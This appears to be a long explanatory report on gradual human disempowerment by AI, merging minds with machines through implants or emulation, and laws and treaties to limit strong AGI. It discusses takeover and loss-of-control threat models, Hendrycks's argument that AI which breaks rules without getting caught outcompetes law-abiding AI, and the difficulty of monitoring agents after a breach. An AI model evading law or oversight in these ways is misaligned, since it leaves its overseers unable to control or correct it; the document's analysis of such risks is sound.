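But companies can also lose out to competitors if they hand work to AI too soon. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant, which it said did the work of 700 people. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while human staff took eleven. But it handled unusual cases badly, and Klarna's chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Competition favours delegation only where AI can do the whole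 job well enough, as strong AGI usually could.

Hendrycks also claims that competition will favour selfish AI. Natural selection requires variants that differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. Hendrycks expects AI to meet these conditions because companies will give their systems different instructions, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. An AI that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so Hendrycks expects it to generally do better.

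This is less certain than the pressure to delegate, because people choose which AI systems to copy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that selection can favour aligned AI if people are more likely to restore aligned systems after failures. After a huge cyberattack, for instance, people might rebuild the systems that had served them well and leave the others switched off. This supports Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines might treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. But aligned AI's advantage shrinks as AI becomes able to restore itself, or becomes so common that people can repair only a small part of it.

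Selection also has less variation to act on when there are few developers. According to figures that Chin and colleagues cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through paid interfaces in 2025. Three companies are easier to supervise than thousands, but a mistake in one of their models could affect a large part of the economy at once.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

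A minister with good reason to reject an AI's advice would still need to know enough to do so. Russell told NDTV that people are already gradually handing the running of civilisation over to AI. An office worker teaches an AI to do his job and is then fired, and the same thing happens in governments and universities. As people do less of the thinking, their abilities weaken and they depend on AI even more. Russell called this a "vicious cycle" that leads only to "cognitive enfeeblement" and surrender to the machines.

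Some experiments suggest that relying on AI can leave people less able to work without it. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which people worked on fractions or reading comprehension with an AI assistant until the researchers removed it without warning. These people then solved 57% of the fractions problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up on more problems. Preliminary work by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) linked persistent reliance on AI for essay writing to weaker neural, linguistic and cognitive performance. Rani and colleagues (2026) found that AI tools help people to spot misinformation, but that after prolonged use people become worse at spotting it without them.

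The trials are good evidence that AI help can reduce what people do unaided, but much weaker evidence of a lasting decline. Part of the gap in the fractions test may reflect surprise or lack of practice, since the comparison group had worked alone throughout, and a few lessons might close it.

Losing a skill is also harmless if people gain more than they lose. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can now light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but anyone can buy matches. The loss is dangerous when people need the old skill to check its replacement. Someone who has forgotten fractions can still use a calculator, but may not notice when it gives an absurd answer.

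People may fail to check an AI's work even when they have the skill to do so. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly produced. Seven people took part in the four-stage approval, and some signed off without opening the attachments. The offending slogan was reportedly added late without being sent for approval.

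*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies Russell's cycle to institutions. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside AI, so institutions delegate more. People then lose the ability to question the results, and eventually nobody can reverse the arrangement. The final steps are the most doubtful, because an institution can preserve skills on purpose. Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners, but airlines still train pilots in simulators to handle autopilot failures.

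Randazzo and colleagues (2025) found that AI's effect on management consultants' skills depended on how they used it. Those who worked with AI throughout a problem got better at using it, and those who gave it selected subtasks improved in their own field. Those who delegated both the analysis and the judgement improved in neither way. So Russell is wrong that the cycle can lead in only one direction. But the consultants who delegated both also finished quickly, which a firm under pressure might prefer.

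### Could AI advocates, owners or voters keep people in charge?

If AI can outthink people, perhaps each person could have an AI to represent them. In a letter reprinted in SV Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence". He contrasted this with a future in which AI does all valuable work and people live on "a dole of its output". Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with other AI.

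A good advocate would help the citizens in the example understand complicated laws and organise before it was too late. After that it could do less, because even a brilliant negotiator achieves little for a client whom the other side doesn't need. An advocate would also have to be loyal to its user over the company that supplied it, even on questions such as how much tax that company should pay.

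*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI is not necessarily bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over their situation. This holds under Chin and colleagues' definition, as long as people can still change the AI's goals. It also matters whose goals the AI serves. For example, a policing system perfectly aligned with the interior ministry may not help the people it watches.

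Other people trust in ownership, since shareholders could live on AI profits after losing their wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge (2025), who argues that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The landowners stayed rich for a long time, so the example supports a claim about influence better than one about survival. People who live on dividends also depend heavily on the state to protect their property, because those with no useful skills could not earn back lost savings as a worker can.

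Voters might keep their formal power but lose their real power, as British monarchs did. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how to spend the money. He can legally refuse assent to a bill, but no monarch has done so since 1708, so formal power can outlast real power for centuries. But the monarchs noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II fled the country. If voters resisted as hard, the loss of control would not be peaceful, and they might prevent it.

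*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. A coup or a sudden AI takeover might not become obvious until it was too late, whereas a slow loss of influence would leave time to adapt. This is the best objection to the whole argument. Governments have introduced pensions, labour laws and the secret ballot in response to problems that developed over decades.

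Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would have to respond through the same institutions over which they were losing influence. In the numerical example, citizens can insist on reform while they pay 80% of the revenue, but can only ask for it once their share has fallen to 10%. A slow process therefore gives people plenty of time only if they act early. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence now, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complicated legislation has become. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps because companies would profit from evading them.

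Laws could also penalise AI for harming people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this protection lasts only while the penalty stays large compared with what AI can produce. A fine that deters a small firm may not deter one a thousand times richer. Once people have lost their leverage, somebody else has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, people's safety still depends on whether that AI is aligned, although aligning one enforcer may be easier than aligning every AI in the economy.

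*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption that AI would keep progressing without interruption while people lost influence, which is a weak point in the more extreme versions of the argument. AI development needs stable power supplies, chip factories and investors, which a society might not provide if most of its people had lost their livelihoods. Unrest could stop the process before machines could run industry alone, though such a breakdown could also do great harm.

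Researchers disagree about how likely gradual disempowerment is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that it is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI in a way that led to their extinction. Neither figure comes from a reliable method, and they may differ partly because the same outcome can be classified in different ways. The state in the example could count as gradual disempowerment because nobody planned it, or as concentrated power because a few ministers benefit. The mechanism seems more convincing as a way for most people to lose control to a few than as a way for everyone to lose it to machines.

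### Wang's warning against a handover

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a post titled *Superintelligence is Arriving*. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He thought AI could speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor, and found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

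Two days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He said he had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. Wang took this as a sign that AI now had enough intelligence and lacked only specialised know-how, experiments and practical connections to the world. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* says that the proof has passed several computer checks, and cites a report that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. But AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence that it could govern well, because proofs are unusually easy to check, while people may disagree for decades about whether a policy worked.

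Wang called it "lazy thinking" to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. He said a better future was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, replied that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to intervene. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected the warning altogether and said the danger came from the people who control the technology, not from the software.

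Fithian's criticism is fair, but Hendrycks's argument explains why Wang might appeal to the industry as a whole. If Meta alone held back, its rivals could take its customers. Wang said in a follow-up, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), that the path was "not inevitable" and that Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies to use the vast majority of their computing to serve people and customers instead of making AI improve itself. That might slow an intelligence explosion, but it would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment and could even speed it up, because companies would hand over work and decisions to AI by buying these services.

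## Could people keep up by joining their minds to machines?

Wang's warning about a handover of power from people to AI assumes that the two remain separate. Some people in the industry hope to avoid that handover by joining them. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people may need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their collective grasp on the world.

Joining a mind to a machine can mean three different things. A brain-computer interface carries signals between the brain and a computer, in one or both directions, but the brain still does its own thinking. Whole-brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, so the thinking would happen on a computer. A close working partnership needs no surgery, because the person and the AI communicate by screen, keyboard or voice. An objection to one of these may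 not apply to the others. For example, someone with an implant still thinks at the speed of neurons, but an emulation might run much faster.

### The case for merging

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that people will merge with their machines. He now advises Subsense, a company that wants to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with a magnetic headset. International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* quotes him as saying "we want to merge the smartphone with the brain". He thinks separate devices slow people's access to AI. At the event where he said this, Subsense showed a headset that did not work yet.

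Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, also bases his argument on speed. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said that an AI able to communicate at terabits a second would find a conversation with a person "like talking to a tree", and that even a friendly AI might get bored. Neuralink's long-term aim is therefore to increase the amount of information that can pass between people and AI each second. Musk guessed that implants might reach a megabit (a million bits) a second within five years.

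Sam Altman's main concern in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, is conflict between people and AI. He argues that superhuman AI is going to happen unless people destroy themselves first, and that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight. A merge would put people and AI on one team whose members care about each other, so he calls it "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he argues, people might be only a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

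The weakest step in Altman's argument is from being on one team to having shared interests. People belong to one species and still fight wars. The merge would also have to include nearly everyone, because people who refused to merge and AI systems without human partners could still compete with the merged beings. Merging would prevent little conflict if an AI's goals were already good, and if they were harmful, a direct link to somebody's brain would give it another way to pursue them. Merging would help most if an AI's goals were still forming and constant contact with a person improved them, but Altman doesn't explain how this would work.

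Altman now describes his aims differently. The Nation (2026) reports that in May he said OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that the merge he described in 2017 would itself make humanity disappear.

### What implants can do so far

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. To speak through the implant, a person tries to say a sentence or imagines saying it. The electrodes pick up the signals the brain sends towards the tongue and larynx. Software turns these signals into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and then into words, which a synthetic voice speaks.

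*Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) describes how Kenneth Schock used a Neuralink implant to say "I love you" in a reconstruction of his old voice. Schock has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. The implant responds to deliberate effort and does not read stray thoughts or memories.

On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced that one participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and an error rate of 5.8%. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) stresses that this is an early result from one person. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) notes that the result has no scientific or regulatory confirmation, while other groups publish theirs in peer-reviewed journals. A Stanford team had already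 reached 62 words a minute in 2023, so Neuralink's figure would be a useful but not revolutionary improvement.

Neuralink has also connected the implant to Grok, the AI made by another of Musk's companies. In October, its engineers spent 72 hours at a participant's home. He could think the words "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and Grok would take over the computer to carry it out. He also phoned his wife using the synthetic voice. Neuralink has tried these prototypes with one participant, and CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company has published no detailed figures for their accuracy or reliability.

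Only about 100 people worldwide have received such implants in clinical trials, at least 21 of them from Neuralink, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). The benefit can justify brain surgery for someone who can't speak or move, but a healthy office worker would take the same surgical risk for much less benefit. Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that implants for healthy people might be worth considering once thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk. Neuralink, with at least 21 patients so far, is a long way from that.

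Merge Labs hopes to avoid deep surgery by using ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, whereas electrodes reach a few millimetres and detect only nearby neurons. It plans to combine ultrasound with proteins that would attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect. Altman co-founded Merge in a personal capacity, and his company, OpenAI, is also an investor. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment by saying that brain interfaces will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that Merge has raised 252 million dollars.

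Most of this technology doesn't yet exist in a usable form. Merge hasn't said how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, but no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Alex Blania, a co-founder, expects the work to take "many years".

Ultrasound can already track blood flow without such proteins, and blood flow rises where neurons are active. In June another company, Aleph, published what it believes is the most detailed image of a living human brain's blood vessels taken through the skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) argues that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, too little to read thoughts. This is probably right. Blood flow may show much more of the brain than electrodes do, but more slowly,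 because it takes seconds to respond fully to a burst of activity, and a speaker says several words in that time.

### How far has brain emulation got?

The information in a human brain would be fairly easy to store. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) multiplies about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, by 5 bits for the strength of each. This gives roughly 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives.

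Obtaining the data is much harder. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Another team mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue that year, and the images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger, so its raw images would take up over a billion terabytes. These would then have to be reduced to Zheng and Meister's 50 terabytes.

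Emulating a brain also takes more than a map of its wiring. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists published its wiring in 1986, but decades later they still had no model that reproduced everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but gives much less information about how strongly they affect each other or how experience changes them.

Results from the fly are more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from its wiring map, treating every neuron as a simple unit that fires when it receives enough input. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and extends its mouthparts to feed. But this is a basic reflex common to flies, whereas a person would expect an emulation of herself to have her own memories.

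If emulation worked, it could speed up thought itself. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. One emulation running a thousand times faster than life would therefore need roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations a second, or between 1% and all of the world computing capacity that he assumed. As more chips were made, some people would be able to afford this long before everyone could. An emulation that had to reproduce every neuron might also need far more computing power than a machine that merely matched a person's abilities.

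AI companies don't need to scan anyone's brain to build strong AGI, so it will probably come first. It might then speed up the neuroscience, but people would have to keep control of it while they waited.

### The speed of thought

Unlike an emulation, a person with an implant still has a biological brain. Whether a faster link would help depends on how fast that brain can produce something to send. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 well-chosen questions can single out one thing from about a million (2²⁰). The other player thought of that thing within a few seconds, which suggests that even unconstrained thought runs at about 10 bits a second or less.

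Written English carries less information than it seems to, because readers can guess much of what comes next. After a "q", for instance, the letter "u" tells them almost nothing. On average, each character carries about 1 bit, so the information rate of a text is

bits per second = (words per minute ÷ 60) × characters per word × bits per character

With 6 characters a word, including the space, Neuralink's result comes to

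75 ÷ 60 × 6 × 1 = 7.5 bits a second

Zheng and Meister count 5 characters a word, which would make the rate 6.25 bits a second. Errors lower it further. By their count, an expert typist at 120 words a minute produces 10 bits a second, and they find similar rates in very different activities.

| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Professional play of the video game StarCraft | 10 |
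| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving is the best evidence that slow fingers are not the main problem. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion looked at his cube for 5.5 seconds, then put on a blindfold and solved it. He therefore took in 65 ÷ 5.5 = 11.8 bits a second before he made any moves.

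The table also shows that 10 bits a second is a rough figure. The estimate for speech is about three times the one for listening, partly because it allows less for how predictable language is. The range is still narrow compared with Musk's ambitions. The Neuralink user could become only a third faster if the limit is 10 bits a second, or nearly seven times as fast if it is 50. Even at 50, a megabit link would have 20,000 times the capacity anyone could use.

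Zheng and Meister call the belief that people have far more to say than they can express "the Musk illusion". A person could think any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if they have all of them to express, but people think only one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, which they suggest a telephone could handle.

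### Is there more to send than words?

Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a speaker compresses a concept into a few syllables and hopes the listener will reconstruct it. Much is lost on the way, and he thinks much of the brain's work goes into the compression. On this view, typing and speech are slow because they come after the compression, and an implant that read the concept directly could send far more.

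Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings might exist, and says that only experiments can show how large it is. But Musk's argument assumes that the brain already holds a finished thought, ready to send. An electrode may instead pick up several half-formed candidates, and a person often finds out what she thinks by choosing among them. Short sentences also convey a lot because the listener already knows the background. "He's done it again" can convey a whole story to a friend, but a stranger would not understand it without the shared history, which an implant would not provide. Musk conceded that compression may be useful because it forces people to decide what matters.

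Some signals in the nervous system are faster. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control people need to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including it would give a "vastly higher" rate. An implant that used these signals might let someone operate a robot body gracefully. But Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and judging what an AI is doing is a conscious task.

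Matt Angle runs Paradromics, an implant company, so he has a commercial interest in the question. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and the right hoop if it shows a dog. Each decision carries one bit of information, but the fun comes from seeing the picture and making the shot. A paralysed person who could only answer "left" or "right" would miss nearly all of that. This is a strong argument for better implants for patients, but a richer experience of basketball wouldn't help anyone keep up with a superintelligence.

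Angle also explains why implants need so many electrodes to produce so few bits. A speed camera takes a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. Likewise, more electrodes can make an implant more accurate even if its user has no more to say. Jiang therefore expects large early gains for people who have lost their speech or movement, then diminishing returns once forming and confirming a thought is the slowest step.

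The other direction, from machine to brain, matters at least as much, because people who want to control AI have to understand what it is doing. The agents in the July breach exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. If each contained 100 words (an invented figure), someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 19 days to read them all. Sending the text straight into the brain would help only if the brain could also understand it faster.

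Some people hope that an implant could install knowledge or skills directly. Jiang doubts this for physical skills. A pianist's brain has adapted to her own hands, muscles and hearing through years of correcting mistakes, and the same pattern of activity would not fit somebody else's body. Stimulation might still speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could ever write facts or abstract ideas into a brain, which would matter more for keeping up with AI than physical skills would.

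### Would competition remove the human part?

If people can't think much faster, a person merged with an AI may lose to an AI working alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI needs 1 second to prepare a business decision, and its human partner needs 10 seconds to read and answer and 50 seconds to think. A perfect implant would remove the 10 seconds and cut the total from 61 seconds to 51, while an AI working alone would need only 1 second. The implant saves only a small share of the time whenever thinking takes much longer than communicating. The competitive pressure to delegate that Hendrycks describes would then apply to merged people too.

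Zheng and Meister compare people to a snail on a motorway. Roads suit people because people designed them for creatures that process about 10 bits a second. Once machines do all the driving, engineers can redesign the roads for much faster minds, and people would be wise to stay off them.

A close partnership without an implant has the same weakness, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people sometimes overruled it when it was right. The experiments used AI from before mid-2023, and teams did better at creating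 things than at making decisions. Training might teach people when to defer. But if the pattern holds, teams will lose their advantage in one task after another as AI improves.

Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people could be a "source of will". This is his best reason for keeping them involved, and it doesn't depend on speed. In the human brain, he said, the clever cortex puts much of its effort into satisfying the simpler limbic system, which supplies desires such as hunger and lust. He considers people cyborgs already, because their phones and computers form a third layer that serves the other two. AI could become a much cleverer third layer and still try to satisfy the limbic system.

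The analogy is imperfect because an AI could survive without its user, whereas a cortex can't survive without the rest of the brain. The AI would keep serving its user only if it had the right goals, so the problem of alignment would remain. The argument also weakens the case for implants. If the human contribution is to supply goals, a microphone is fast enough, because a goal such as "cure malaria" takes very little bandwidth to convey.

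Emulated people might escape the speed limit, but they would have to compete with each other for work. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulated workers could copy themselves so cheaply that their wages would fall close to the cost of running them. An emulation that gave up holidays, friendships or an interest in music would be cheaper to employ than one that kept them. People who kept up this way could therefore lose much of what they wanted to protect.

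### Who would run the device?

A worker with a merged mind would depend on whoever supplied the link. Several companies that made implants to restore sight have gone out of business. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, this has left hundreds of blind people with useless or failing devices and nobody to repair them. A person whose job required an implant would be in a weak position if its maker raised the subscription price, because switching to a competitor might require another brain operation.

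Privacy would also be harder to protect. According to *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова*, the Australian Human Rights Commission found that 24 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies could sell their users' data. Neuralink was not among the 30. Its current implant requires deliberate effort from the user, but Jiang warns that more powerful decoders could pick up words that someone is reading silently, suppressing or only considering. An employer might then learn what a worker had chosen not to say in a meeting.

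The supplier could also influence what the user appears to say. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.75 bits, but in ordinary English it carries only about 1 because the text is predictable. Speech decoders exploit this predictability by using a language model to guess the most likely words when the brain signals are unclear. If the signals couldn't distinguish "I won't sign" from "I want to sign", the model's training would affect which sentence it produced. The user could correct a mistake only if she noticed it.

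Asking her to confirm every sentence would reduce this danger but slow her down. Jiang argues that a decoded signal counts as the user's own expression only once she has selected and authorised it, so at high speeds confirmation becomes the bottleneck. The off-switch game involves the same trade-off. A company that markets its device as fast would have a reason to ask users for confirmation less often.

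Musk presents Neuralink partly as a way to spread power. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as hoping for "a sort of democratization of intelligence". This might happen if many firms offered compatible devices and users could choose which AI to connect, but in the October test, both the implant and the AI came from Musk's own companies. In *The Merge*, Altman says that phones already control people and that he finds algorithms very hard to resist. He takes this as a sign that the merge has begun, but it is also a good reason to worry about an implant, which he couldn't put away as he can a phone.

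### Would it still be the same person?

Suppose surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. She notices nothing, and it would be strange to say that she had died. The surgeons then replace the rest, one at a time. If no single replacement can end her existence, she must survive all 86 billion. Kurzweil and others who see a person as a pattern of information, rather than as particular matter, welcome this conclusion.

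The argument proves less than it seems to, because the woman might gradually cease to exist without any one neuron making the difference. The same reasoning would imply that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit considered cases like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He concluded that "Would it still be me?" sometimes has no answer, even for someone who knows all the facts. He thought what matters is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, which can be partial. To support this view, he imagined a machine that scans a traveller and builds a replica on Mars. If the original traveller stays alive on Earth, two people remember the same childhood equally well. They can't both be the person who entered the machine, because they are two different people. Yet the replica's memories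 and character are the same as if the machine had destroyed the original. Parfit concluded that having such a replica is about as good as ordinary survival.

This would reassure anyone who wants to upload her mind, but many people can't believe it, because the traveller on Earth would hardly agree to be shot just because his replica was doing well. The American philosopher Susan Schneider is much more cautious, arguing in *Artificial You* (2019) that a mind is not simply a program and that nobody knows whether the right kind of chip would be conscious. Someone who replaced too much of her brain, believing she was improving her life, might therefore die.

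In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a reason to think consciousness would survive. If it faded as the chips took over, the woman would at some point have only dim experiences but still say, with apparent sincerity, that the colours around her were bright. Chalmers found it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own mind. His argument has force, but it doesn't prove such a mistake impossible. Schneider proposes a test in which surgeons replace part of someone's brain with a chip and ask whether any conscious experience has gone. A "yes" would be useful evidence against the chip, but a "no" would be less informative, because a chip that sent exactly the same signals as the missing neurons would make the patient give the same answers even if some experience had gone.

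None of this is a serious worry for someone with 1,024 electrodes, whose brain is almost entirely intact, and it would matter little if she used an AI assistant that she could switch off. The worry grows with the machine's share of her thinking. If AI made 99 of every 100 of her decisions and gradually changed what she wanted, she might lose the continuity of character that Parfit cared about, even if every neuron remained in place.

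People might upload even if it were uncertain that they would survive. If emulations earned more or ran the leading companies, people who believed they would survive the procedure would have an advantage over those who refused it. Their success would not show that they had been right, because an emulation with the original person's memories would say the procedure had worked whether or not that person had survived.

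## Can laws and treaties decide whether and how strong AGI is built?

If people can't speed up their own minds enough to keep pace with strong AGI, they could try to limit the machines instead. Governments already limit other dangerous technologies, for example by requiring a regulator's approval before anyone opens a nuclear power station or sells a new medicine. Proposals for AI range from making developers publish safety plans to banning strong AGI outright. Stricter proposals could prevent more harm but require more cooperation between governments that distrust each other.

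### Disclosure, audit and liability

Under the mildest proposals, developers would have to report what they are building and let outsiders check it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants companies to report the computing behind any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The reported total would include the computing behind any earlier model whose answers helped to train the new one. Otherwise a company could train a small model to copy a huge one and report only the small model's computing.

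An audit lets outsiders check whether a company's reports are true. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every developer of the most advanced AI. Purser says oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach had this problem when they relied on one of the models involved to read the records. Even a good audit can't stop a dangerous release unless the law gives someone the power to act on its findings.

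Liability law can make dangerous AI systems expensive for their developers. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers would have to pay for the harm these systems cause, even if nobody proved they had been careless. Victims could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

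But the threat of a lawsuit works poorly against the largest harms. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. A company that could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt would expect to pay only $50 million, so it might still profit from the release. Nobody could sue after human extinction. Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale risks, but thinks legislators could introduce it quickly while they design something stronger.

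### Licences and caps on computing

A licence requires the developer to show that a system is safe before releasing it, or even before training it. In Aguirre's scheme, a system strong in two of the three properties would need registration before training and an independently audited safety case before release. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. A system strong in all three would also need approval before training, and its developer would have to guarantee that people could control it and that nobody could remove its off switch. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for a strong AGI, so the licence would amount to a ban until somebody did.

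Regulators can't easily measure a model's abilities before it exists, but they can count the computing that goes into it. Aguirre therefore proposes, as a backstop, capping training at 10²⁷ operations in total and the running of a system at 10²⁰ operations a second. No developer had reached the training cap when he wrote in March 2025.

On Restrepo's figures for the human brain, the running cap would still allow a system to do as much computing as 100 to 10,000 brains. Aguirre designed the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He admits that they probably wouldn't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, so licences and liability would have to do that.

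In November 2025, MIRI published a much stricter draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Members of a coalition led by the United States and China would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

### How inspectors could enforce a cap

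Advanced AI chips are hard to make in secret. Aguirre points out that one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. A few firms, such as Nvidia, design them. Governments could therefore control the supply by regulating a handful of companies.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. Assuming an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, which is a reasonable figure, a developer would need about 80,000 of them to reach 10²⁷ operations in a year. With cooling, the chips would draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 90,000 American homes.

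MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations is harder to police because a developer could reach it in a year with only 80 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building. This is why the draft sets the registration limit so low. A cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the cap.

The chips could help with enforcement. Each one can hold a secret key that it uses to sign messages, and an inspector can time its replies. If a signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The method would fail if somebody extracted the key and put it in another device.

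Aguirre also suggests chips that connect only to approved partners, or that stop after a certain amount of work until a regulator renews their permission. Similar features already block stolen phones, but this precedent is only partly reassuring, because a government has more resources to break a chip's security than a thief has to break a phone's.

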